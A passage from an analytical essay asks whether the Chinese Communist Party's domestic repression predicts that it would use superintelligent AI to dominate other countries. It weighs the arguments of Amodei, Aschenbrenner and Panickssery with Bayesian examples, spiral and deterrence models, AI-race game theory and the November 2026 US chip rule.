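Even if fear were the party's only motive for repression, foreigners would not necessarily be safe. The party regards many of the ideas it fears as Western, and Taiwan shows China's citizens that a Chinese-speaking society can govern itself democratically. Mark Haas's theory that leaders feel threatened by governments with distant ideologies fits this case well. A party afraid of foreign ideas might try to control foreigners to feel safe at home.

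### From citizens to foreigners

The Chinese government already tries to control what some people abroad say and do. The national security law it imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 by its terms applies to offenses that foreigners commit in other countries. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of a million Hong Kong dollars for information leading to the arrest of activists in exile. When Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine. In 2022 the Chinese ambassador to France said that people in Taiwan would need re-education after unification.

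*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that he asks the wrong question, because autocracy concerns how a government treats its own people, whereas a country threatens others only if it is "aggressive". The distinction is useful, but the two traits may still be related. Critics have to show that the relation is weak, and the best way to do that is to look at what China has done abroad.

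Panickssery notes that China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual defense treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and alliances across Europe and Asia. China spends 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, against 3.4 percent in the United States. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has settled almost all its land border disputes in central and southeast Asia by compromise, often accepting the smaller part of the contested land.

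Some of his claims are too strong. He writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country it does not border, nor covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. But the Yuan dynasty, founded by the Mongols, sent fleets against Japan in 1274 and 1281, and a Ming fleet captured a Sri Lankan king around 1411. Under Mao, China armed communist rebels who wanted to overthrow the governments of Burma and Thailand. China also attacked two of its neighbors, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. It has 14 land neighbors, so it could be dangerous to a great many people even if it attacked only them. Still, its recent record is much more restrained than that of the United States.

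China's border compromises offer only limited reassurance about how it would use superintelligent AI. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving the People's Republic and found that it had offered concessions in 17, mostly when its government faced threats to its rule at home. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, for example, it settled its borders with Burma and Nepal. If Fravel is right, insecurity at home has made China more willing to compromise abroad. Superintelligent AI could make the government secure at home, which would remove one reason to compromise.

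Scholars also disagree about what China says it wants. *What Does China Want?*, by Kang, Wong and Chan, examines about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concludes that China's aims are limited to its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. Some critics of the paper point to China's growing willingness to take risks. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) also draws on party texts, but argues that Beijing has been trying to displace American leadership, first in Asia and then in the world.

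Party texts written for officials, who need to know what to do, are better evidence than those written for foreigners. But even if we read them correctly, they would show only what the party wants while others can resist it, because leaders who do not expect to rule the world have little reason to write plans for ruling it.

Most of China's pressure on foreigners concerns China itself, including its territory, its critics and its reputation. This is better evidence that its government wants others to stop challenging it than that it wants to run their countries. With overwhelming power, it might demand that no newspaper anywhere criticize the party and that no country shelter Chinese exiles. That would be a serious loss of freedom, but much less than the conquest Aschenbrenner fears.

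### Whether power would change its aims

Amodei's best evidence that the party would still want control if it had much more power is that it did not relax as China grew richer and more powerful. In his 2024 essay, he recalls that American policymakers believed free trade would make China more liberal as it became wealthier, and it did not. The economy grew more than tenfold in dollar terms between 2001 and 2021, and by the end the party was imprisoning more people for their beliefs and tolerating less criticism than at the start. But wealth did not make the party safe from its own people, and may have made it more nervous by creating an educated middle class, whereas superintelligent AI might make it safe.

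A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might repress less. If small drones could stop any uprising, he would have little to gain from jailing someone for a joke. But entrenched dictatorships have seldom relaxed. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and its government remains one of the most repressive in the world. The Soviet Union released most of its political prisoners in the years after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao died, but neither change came from a leader who had started to feel safe.

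Making a ruler safe might not be enough to end his repression. Suppose staying in power is worth 1,000 to him, and repression lowers his yearly chance of being overthrown by 2 percentage points. Repression is then worth 20 a year to him, and he will do it if it costs 5. Now suppose AI makes him so secure that repression lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which makes it worth 0.1. If repression still costs 5, he will stop, but if AI also cuts the cost to 0.05, he will carry on. The outcome depends on whether AI reduces the danger faster than it reduces the cost of repression, and the proponents expect it to make surveillance extremely cheap. A ruler who repressed for the sake of control would carry on in either case.

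Panickssery raises another objection to his own argument. A European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a country with almost no army that had barely left its own continent, but soon afterwards Americans were dismantling European empires. So countries may become aggressive once they are strong enough, however peaceful they seemed before. On this view, China has been restrained because it lacked the navy to act aggressively.

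This is a good reason to discount China's restraint, but it does not help the argument from repression. If strong states become aggressive whatever they were like before, then the camps in Xinjiang give us no further reason to expect Chinese aggression, and we should fear the United States as much as China. Panickssery says that this argument must rest on a general view of human nature and government.

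The American example can also support the other side. By 1895 the United States had already conquered much of its own continent, and in 1893 its marines landed in Honolulu while American planters overthrew the queen of Hawaii. The observer in Panickssery's example would have predicted its later conduct better by asking how it treated people who could not resist it than by measuring its army. This gives some support for treating China's repression of Uyghurs, who cannot resist the government, as a sign of what it might do elsewhere. But it is only one case, and unlike the Uyghurs, most of the people the United States conquered on its own continent were not its citizens.

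One reader replied to Panickssery that China would obviously take over the world if it could do so easily, with few resources and a near certainty of success. But states often leave weak neighbors alone. The United States could have annexed most of the Caribbean in the twentieth century, but it occupied several countries there and eventually withdrew. Whether China would take over other countries depends on how much it would value the gains from ruling them, which is the point in dispute.

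### What AI would remove

The Chinese government is restrained now because other countries can resist it and because it needs people to carry out its orders. Proponents of the argument think AI could remove both restraints.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how a technological lead could overcome resistance. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AIs doing research would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He even expects such a lead to defeat nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles.

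The Gulf War shows that technology can win battles quickly, but not that the winner can then rule the defeated country. When the United States conquered the whole of Iraq in 2003, it beat the army within weeks and then fought insurgents for years. A state planning to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons would also have to be nearly certain of finding all of them, since a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's largest cities. It could not test the plan beforehand. Amodei is more cautious than Aschenbrenner. He says only that he is not sure nuclear deterrence would hold, and suggests that a country might be taken over through AI surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to retaliate.

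Amodei's point about obedience is harder to answer. His 2026 essay argues that autocracies are limited because they need humans to carry out orders, and humans often refuse to be as cruel as their rulers want. Drones and surveillance software would not refuse. They could also do much of the work of an occupying army, which would make ruling a conquered country far easier than it was in Iraq. Aschenbrenner argues that a robotic army that obeyed a single leader would end the risk of coups.

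That could matter abroad as well as at home, because Weeks found that civilian dictators start fewer disputes when their colleagues can remove them. A leader with a robotic army would no longer need his colleagues. So even if China's present system were fairly cautious about war, superintelligent AI could make it less cautious.

The argument also depends on China getting the advantage, which its proponents' own figures make look unlikely for now. Anthropic estimates that American AI systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, China catches up and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, which would matter a great deal but fall short of world conquest. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter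 ChinAI, questions Anthropic's assumption that transformative AI will arrive so soon. If it takes a decade or more, others will have longer to catch up with any leader, and today's knowledge of the party's aims will be less reliable by then.

### What repression adds to the estimate

Suppose an analyst has not yet considered repression, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese government would use a decisive advantage to dominate other countries. If it would, she thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it would also be repressive at home. She still needs one more number, which is the chance that it would be repressive at home even if it would not dominate others. Call this *r*. Her new estimate is

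$$P(\text{dominate} \mid \text{represses}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + r \times 0.7}$$

| Chance of repression if it would not dominate others (*r*) | New estimate that it would dominate |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 30 percent |
| 80 percent | 34 percent |
| 50 percent | 45 percent |
| 30 percent | 58 percent |
| 10 percent | 80 percent |

How much learning about the repression changes her mind depends on *r*. If *r* is 80 percent, her mind barely changes, but if it is 30 percent, she goes from thinking domination unlikely to thinking it more likely than not. People who find the argument from repression obvious may be assuming a low *r*, meaning that a government with no wish to dominate others would probably not censor the press or jail its critics.

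For China, *r* is probably high. A party that rules 1.4 billion people without competitive elections, and that watched the Soviet party lose power, has strong reasons to silence opponents whatever it wants abroad. The communist parties of Vietnam, Laos and Cuba also jail their critics. It is hard to imagine the Chinese Communist Party staying in power without repression, so the mere fact that it represses people is very weak evidence about its foreign aims.

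Proponents could make a stronger argument from narrower evidence. Most one-party states do not lock up hundreds of thousands of members of a minority to change how they think. Suppose a Chinese government that would dominate others had a 20 percent chance of doing this, and one that would not had an 8 percent chance. The estimated probability that China's government would dominate others would then rise from 30 to 52 percent, even though the detentions were unlikely in either case.

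The figures 20 and 8 would be reasonable if governments that want to remake a minority's beliefs also tend to want to remake foreigners. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union persecuted whole peoples and also conquered their neighbors. But Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, another mostly Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017 and has shown no interest in ruling anyone abroad. There are too few such cases to show whether the pattern is generally true.

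Five of the seven charges Aschenbrenner lists against the party are mainly about how it rules, including the camps, the surveillance and Xi's indefinite hold on power. If each had the same likelihood ratio as repression does when *r* is 80 percent, and they were independent, together they would raise a probability of 30 percent to 50 percent. But they mostly describe one thing, a party determined to stay in power by force, so together they raise it by much less. The other two charges, that China means to take Taiwan and that it wants a world order centered on itself, are about foreign policy and are better evidence of its foreign aims than anything about repression.

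The starting figure of 30 percent may already reflect China's repression, because most people who have an opinion about China formed it knowing that the country is a dictatorship. If they update on its repression again, they count the same evidence twice.

The result also has to be multiplied by the chance that China gets a decisive advantage. If that chance is 10 percent, the chance that China both gets the advantage and uses it to dominate others is about 3 percent with the lower estimate of 34 percent and about 6 percent with the higher estimate of 58 percent. Either may be enough to justify precautions, depending on their drawbacks.

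### Compared with an American lead

The claim that China would dominate other countries is separate from the claim that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Suppose the United States had a 40 percent chance of using a decisive advantage to force other countries into line, and China had a 34 percent chance, but Chinese domination would be three times as bad to live under as American domination. The Chinese lead would be worse, even though China would be less likely to abuse it. If China's chance were only 10 percent, the American lead would be worse. Judging which lead is worse therefore requires estimating how likely each government is to dominate other countries and how bad its domination would be.

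The premises give a mixed picture of the United States. Americans can criticize their president, vote him out and sue his government, and nothing in their country today resembles the camps in Xinjiang. But if repression is weak evidence that a state will be aggressive, the absence of such repression is also weak evidence that the United States will show restraint.

There is more direct evidence of how the United States treats foreigners than of how China does. The CIA helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and American troops invaded Iraq in 2003. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. Panickssery argues that Americans have a missionary tradition of spreading their principles abroad, which China lacks. Defenders of the United States can point to the late 1940s, when it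 alone had atomic bombs. It used that period to rebuild Western Europe, and it returned Japan and West Germany to elected governments. But it had few bombs, and its voters wanted the soldiers home, so its conduct then is only a partial guide to what it would do with superintelligent AI.

American aims may also change more easily. A LessWrong commenter sees this as a benefit, because voters would have a few chances to change course before anyone locked in the long-term future. But the aims could change for the worse, and a president with a decisive advantage might not let the next election matter.

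AI would weaken restraints in both countries. Amodei, who puts democracies second on his list of dangers, writes that AI tools take so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards protecting its own citizens. He thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without breaking the Constitution, and use AI to work out what most citizens think of the government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June 2026 essay presents the state as a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. Congress and the courts limit a president partly because officials and soldiers follow the law when he does not. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, that limit would depend on who controlled the machines.

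Amodei also hopes a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he supports helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He means this as a defense of freedom, and many people would welcome it. But it is a stated plan to use an AI advantage against other governments, and he does not have that kind of evidence about China's foreign aims.

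Some good reasons to prefer an American lead do not depend on which country is more aggressive. LessWrong commenters mention that a free press makes it easier to find out about accidents and reckless decisions, and that more people in the United States work on keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of last year. If superintelligent AI could escape human control, these differences might matter more than either government's intentions.

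Policymakers also rarely choose between an American and a Chinese monopoly. Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that the usual choice is between China having such systems 6 to 12 months after the United States and 3 to 6 months after. A policy that changes the gap by a few months needs a different justification from one that determines which country rules the world.

### People already under the party's rule

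China's repression is much better evidence of how the party would treat its own citizens than of how it would treat foreigners. To predict that the party would use powerful AI against Chinese citizens, one need only assume that it will keep doing what it does now with better tools, not that it wants to control foreigners or will beat the United States to superintelligence. Amodei thinks that a totalitarian outcome may be the default in China, and that the Chinese people are the ones most likely to suffer from it. Even if the danger is not to Americans, as *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* takes him to concede, it is still a danger to more than a billion people.

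An American lead might do little to protect people in China. Surveillance does not require the best AI, and Amodei himself worries that several powers could each use AI to repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. Keeping chips from China might slow the party's use of AI for repression. To stop it, the United States would have to force the party to change or remove it from power, which is the kind of American aggression Panickssery warns about.

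Beijing regards Taiwan and Hong Kong as part of China, so its treatment of its citizens is fairly direct evidence of how it would treat people there. It had promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy until 2047, but in 2020, when it faced little risk in breaking that promise, it imposed the national security law, under which courts have since jailed many of the city's leading democrats. Taiwan's 23 million people have good reason to expect something similar if China gained enough power to take the island.

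Citizens of other authoritarian countries could suffer even if China never conquered them. Anthropic argues that China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped foreign autocrats silence dissent, and better AI would make those exports more effective. Profit alone could motivate the exports.

The argument applies to people in Brazil or France only if the Chinese Communist Party wants power over them, keeps wanting it, and gains an advantage large enough to take it. Its treatment of Uyghurs is some evidence about whether it wants that power, but its conduct towards Brazil and France is better evidence, and so far that has consisted mostly of trade, diplomacy and pressure over what they say about China.

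## How worst-case inference can produce the hostility it assumes

China's conduct towards other countries is partly a response to how they treat it. A government that assumes the worst about China and acts on that assumption may help cause hostile behavior, then take that behavior as proof that it was right.

### A false belief that comes true

The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of mistake in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he described a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. His main example is a sound bank. A rumor spreads that it is about to fail, its customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton thought the same thing could happen between two countries whose leaders believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and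 the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

The process starts when a government assumes its rival is hostile and therefore builds weapons or restricts trade. The rival, which had no hostile plans, feels threatened and does the same. The first government then takes this response as evidence of the hostility it had assumed.

That last step uses the wrong likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is hostile. A hostile state has a 90 percent chance of building up its forces. A peaceful state has a 30 percent chance of doing so if left alone, but a 75 percent chance if its neighbor has just armed. If the analyst's own government has just armed, the ratio is 90 to 75, and the buildup should raise her estimate only to 23 percent. If she forgets what her government did, she will use 90 to 30, and her estimate will rise to 43 percent. After three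 rounds of this, she will be 87 percent sure that the rival is hostile, when she should be 30 percent sure.

So far only her opinion has changed, but the rival's intentions may change too. A security seeker that expects an attack may decide to strike first or to occupy a weak neighbor as a buffer. It then does plan to use force, although it would still prefer to be left alone.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy applies only if the rival was not hostile to begin with. If the rival was hostile all along, the government was right to arm, and its arms may be the reason it is still safe. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know what the rival would have done if nobody had threatened it.

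Even decades later, it can be hard to establish whether a rival was hostile from the start or became hostile in response to how it was treated. On October 3, 1950, Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told India's ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington discounted the warning and sent the troops across, and within a month Chinese soldiers were fighting them. American officials took this as proof of Chinese aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson maintained that the Chinese could not have doubted the peaceful intentions of the United Nations forces. But in June President Truman had sent a fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and now an American army was approaching the Chinese border. For the next two decades the United States refused to recognize the Chinese government, which gave Beijing more reason to think that Washington wanted to overthrow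 it.

American restraint might not have kept China out of the Korean War, although China's intervention looks like the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The historian Chen Jian, who used newly available Chinese sources in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), found that Mao also wanted to promote revolution in Asia and mobilize Chinese society at home, and that he was leaning towards intervention well before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel.

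### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis compared two models of how conflicts between states develop. In the spiral model, the security dilemma drives two states that want only security into an arms race. Each assumes its own peaceful intentions are obvious to the other, so it sees no innocent reason for the other's weapons, and this makes the race worse. Threats worsen the conflict and concessions ease it. In the deterrence model, an aggressor tests a state it believes is weak or irresolute. Concessions encourage the aggressor, and firmness restrains it.

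People who favor the spiral model tend to cite 1914, and those who favor deterrence cite the 1930s, when Hitler followed each British concession with another demand. Jervis pointed out that the two camps disagree mainly about what the rival wants. Both can be right about how states behave, because a state that seeks security may respond as the spiral model predicts and a greedy state as the deterrence model predicts. A hawk who says that "weakness invites aggression" and a dove who says that threats only provoke have therefore both assumed they know what the rival wants.

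The most direct way to find out which model applies is to make a concession and see whether the rival returns it or asks for more. But this test has the same weakness as arms cuts, since a patient aggressor may return the concession and a frightened security seeker may not.

The timing of a rival's military spending over many years is better evidence. If it rises and falls with a neighbor's spending, fear is a likely explanation. If it keeps rising while the neighbor cuts back, the rival probably has motives other than fear of that neighbor. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The American cuts he meant followed the Vietnam War, and Moscow was also arming against China, so even this pattern does not show that the Soviets were greedy.

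Leaders' private conversations with each other would be even better evidence, since they have little reason to mislead their own colleagues about what they fear. Records of these conversations usually become available only after the rivalry is over.

If a rival backs down after a threat, it may have been an aggressor that firmness deterred, or a security seeker that was too weak to resist and will now arm. The two cases look the same for several years.

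### Whether peaceful states have to spiral

Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that states learn to be enemies or friends from how they treat each other, disputing Mearsheimer's view that anarchy pushes even peaceful states into competition. Wendt thought that if an alien civilization made contact, humans would be alert but would interpret its first gesture before attacking, if only to avoid making an enemy of a dangerous visitor. In his view, the risk of misjudging the aliens would not force humans to assume the worst.

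Wendt goes further than Merton. He thinks repeated hostile treatment can change what a state wants as well as what it plans. On his account, a security-seeking state that others treat as an enemy for long enough may come to see itself as their enemy, and its rivals could then no longer calm it just by changing their policies.

China and the United States, though, have a long history with each other, unlike humans and the aliens in Wendt's example. His argument also assumes that governments can interpret a gesture correctly, which Rosato doubts.

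Andrew Kydd raised a different objection to the spiral model in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), arguing that security seekers who reason well do not have to spiral into hostility. A rational government knows that its own weapons look threatening, so it will not take a rival's response as strong evidence of greed. It can also use costly signals to show that it is harmless, and peaceful states have a strong incentive to do so. In his view, a state also reveals its motives by how it treats its minorities and weaker neighbors. He suspected that if two states remain bitter enemies for decades, at least one of them is probably greedy.

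Kydd's argument that a spiral need not happen still allows that one can. His later work on reassurance allows for cases in which there is no signal that a security seeker would send and an aggressor would not. His objection also depends on governments considering how they look to others, which the analyst with the wrong likelihood ratio failed to do.

Experiments suggest that many people forget this. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (*World Politics*, 2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They asked about military tension between the two countries and prompted some randomly chosen respondents to consider it from the other country's point of view. People in both countries tended to see their own side as acting defensively and to miss how threatening it looked to the other, which fits the logic of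 the security dilemma.

Imagining the rival's point of view helped less than scholars had assumed, even though it should help if the spiral comes from failing to see oneself as others do. It could also backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals. That makes sense, because someone who imagines a hostile government's view of the world may conclude that it wants something they could never accept.

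The experiments found this way of thinking in both the American and Chinese publics, which counts against explaining it as a product of either country's culture. They cannot show how members of the Politburo or the National Security Council reason, and they measured opinions at one time rather than tracking a spiral over years.

### What provocation adds to the cost of competing

A government can include the risk of provoking its rival when it decides what to do. Suppose accommodating a rival leads to no loss if the rival is not hostile and a loss of 100 if it is. Competing leads to a loss of 10 if the rival is not hostile, mostly in wasted money, and 40 if it is. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of being hostile, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from accommodating and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 from competing, so competing is the better choice.

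This assumes that the rival's intentions do not depend on the policy. Now suppose that competing turns a share *k* of non-hostile rivals hostile. The expected cost of competing becomes

$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times \big(10(1-k) + 40k\big) = 16 + 24k$$

If *k* is 30 percent, competing costs 23.2, more than the 20 for accommodation. Accommodation has the lower cost whenever *k* is above one-sixth, or about 17 percent. Two officials could agree that the rival has a 20 percent chance of being hostile, and agree on every cost, yet recommend opposite policies because one thinks competing would provoke 10 percent of peaceful rivals and the other thinks 30 percent.

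Accommodation can also change a rival's intentions. A believer in the deterrence model would worry that it tempts non-hostile rivals to become aggressive. If it did so for 5 percent of them, the expected loss from accommodation would rise from 20 to 24, and competing would again be slightly better.

The answer also depends on the stakes. In the table, the chance of hostility is still 20 percent, and competing still turns 30 percent of non-hostile rivals hostile.

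| Cost of accommodating a hostile rival | Cost of competing with a hostile rival | Expected cost of accommodating | Expected cost of competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 23.2 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 200 | 23.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 225.6 |

If a hostile rival could use superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, accommodating it might mean a loss of 1,000, and competing becomes much the better choice even though it makes hostility more likely. This is the strongest reason for assuming the worst. But it holds only if competing with a hostile rival leads to a much smaller loss, as in the second row. In the third row, competing with a hostile rival is also very dangerous, perhaps because it could end in nuclear war, and accommodating is again the better choice. Competing raises the chance of facing a hostile rival from 20 percent to 44 percent. When the stakes are very large, it therefore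 leaves the state worse off unless it prevents at least 55 percent of the harm that a hostile rival would do.

### The dispute over an AI race

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes that the narrative behind such proposals, in which China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

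Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) largely agree. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. But they fear that the American story of a race could goad China into one.

The story that China is racing toward superintelligence may be true even if Americans told it first. Chinese companies do say they want very advanced AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a unilateral American halt by pointing to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that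 his company's goal is artificial general intelligence.

China would probably have competed in AI even if Washington had been friendlier, judging by its government's policies. In 2014 it set up a national fund to build up its chip industry. In July 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition." The United States did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China until five years later.

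A country can compete in AI without racing for a decisive strategic advantage. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mainly about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which a government aiming at a decisive lead would probably forbid. But publishing also suits a country that is behind, because it makes rivals' products harder to sell. And published plans would not reveal a secret program. Overall, the public evidence is much stronger for a Chinese effort to catch up than for a Chinese race to superintelligence.

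The American expectation of a race could still matter a great deal. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack first. Such a powerful system would also be disastrous if humans lost control of it, and it could let a few people at home escape democratic control.

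Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer both to hold back, but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and winning a race against a restrained rival only 8, because of the dangers. If both race, each loses 5, and a state that holds back while the other races loses 20. With *s* as the chance that the rival will hold back, a state should hold back if

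$$10s - 20(1-s) > 8s - 5(1-s)$$

which requires *s* to be above 88 percent. Neither state wants a race, but a government that sees a 20 percent chance that the other is racing will race too. The other can then say that it was right to expect this.

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Whether the two states face a trust dilemma depends on how bad they think losing control of AI would be and how much the winner would gain over the loser. If they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than a catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. In another case, it is rational for the leader to pause while the laggard races to catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore right only if both governments fear losing control of AI enough. Roussel and colleagues grant that the room for a moratorium now looks limited, but see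 signs that this fear is growing.

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers for the United States if it races. It could lose, it could set off a war, or humans could lose control of the AI, since caution takes time and each side would be tempted to skip it. The decision example already includes the first two. The third raises the expected cost of competing whatever the rival's intentions. If racing added a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing 1,000, the expected cost of competing would rise by 50. In the example, that would reverse the choice unless the cost of accommodating a hostile rival were very large.

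Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Both objections depend on predictions about how others would act, as does the worry about China that motivates Aschenbrenner's plan.

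Some precautions make sense whichever side is right. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The same reasoning would support sharing methods for keeping AI under control, and neither government would have to trust the other.

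### The chip rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips, but they could rent computing time on them in other countries. Suppliers now need a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the data center gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licenses. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

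The two governments describe the rule very differently. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the rule only keeps companies from getting around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it and called China "our foremost enemy" in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said on December 1 that Washington was trying to suppress China's AI development, and it described recent Chinese laws as "defensive in nature," according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026). The day before, three American departments had warned companies about those laws and said that Beijing had weaponized its control of rare earths.

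Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out. But on November 24 it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by two months. Beijing had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so it could easily have used the ban again. Then, on November 30, it announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots, which The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls a tit-for-tat move.

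Supporters of the deterrence model can say that Washington stood firm and Beijing held back its best weapon, while supporters of the spiral model can point to the robot controls and expect worse. Both readings require knowing what Beijing would have done without the chip rule, and there are several reasons to doubt that the rule explains much of what Beijing did.

The minerals decision may have more to do with the two countries' trade truce, which expires on January 10. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension roughly matches the truce's timetable, and that a separate ban on selling to American military users remains. The Chinese researcher Zhou Mi presented the extension as goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export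 control on strategic metals* (2026), but a government that wanted to keep its leverage for the January talks would also have extended the suspension.

The robot controls specify details such as weight, speed and the ability to jump, so officials probably began drafting them before November 16. Washington had restricted some foreign robots in July. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown, thinks China is systematically controlling exports of the technologies in which its companies play a key role. If he is right, China might have imposed these controls without any American provocation.

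Rush Doshi attributed the American rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and a businesswoman who American officials believe worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. A rule prompted by a domestic scandal is weak evidence of how Washington would treat China in calmer times. Trump then helped Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, get his job back, hours before Beijing extended the minerals suspension. Chinese officials therefore had a harsh signal and a friendly one to respond to in the same week.

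In a spiral over superintelligence, the most important Chinese responses would be changes in research budgets, secrecy and military plans, which would take several years to appear. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) expect the US curbs to speed the shift to Chinese chips, but China was already trying to make that shift.

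A few weeks of reactions to a single harsh measure cannot show which of the two models is right. A long record of tightening and loosening might, because the models predict different Chinese responses when Washington relaxes. In one early example, Washington let Nvidia resume sales to China in July 2025 of the H20, a chip it had blocked in April. Within weeks Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it. This suggests that China wants its own chips however Washington behaves, but the April block had also given it good reason not to depend on an American supplier again.
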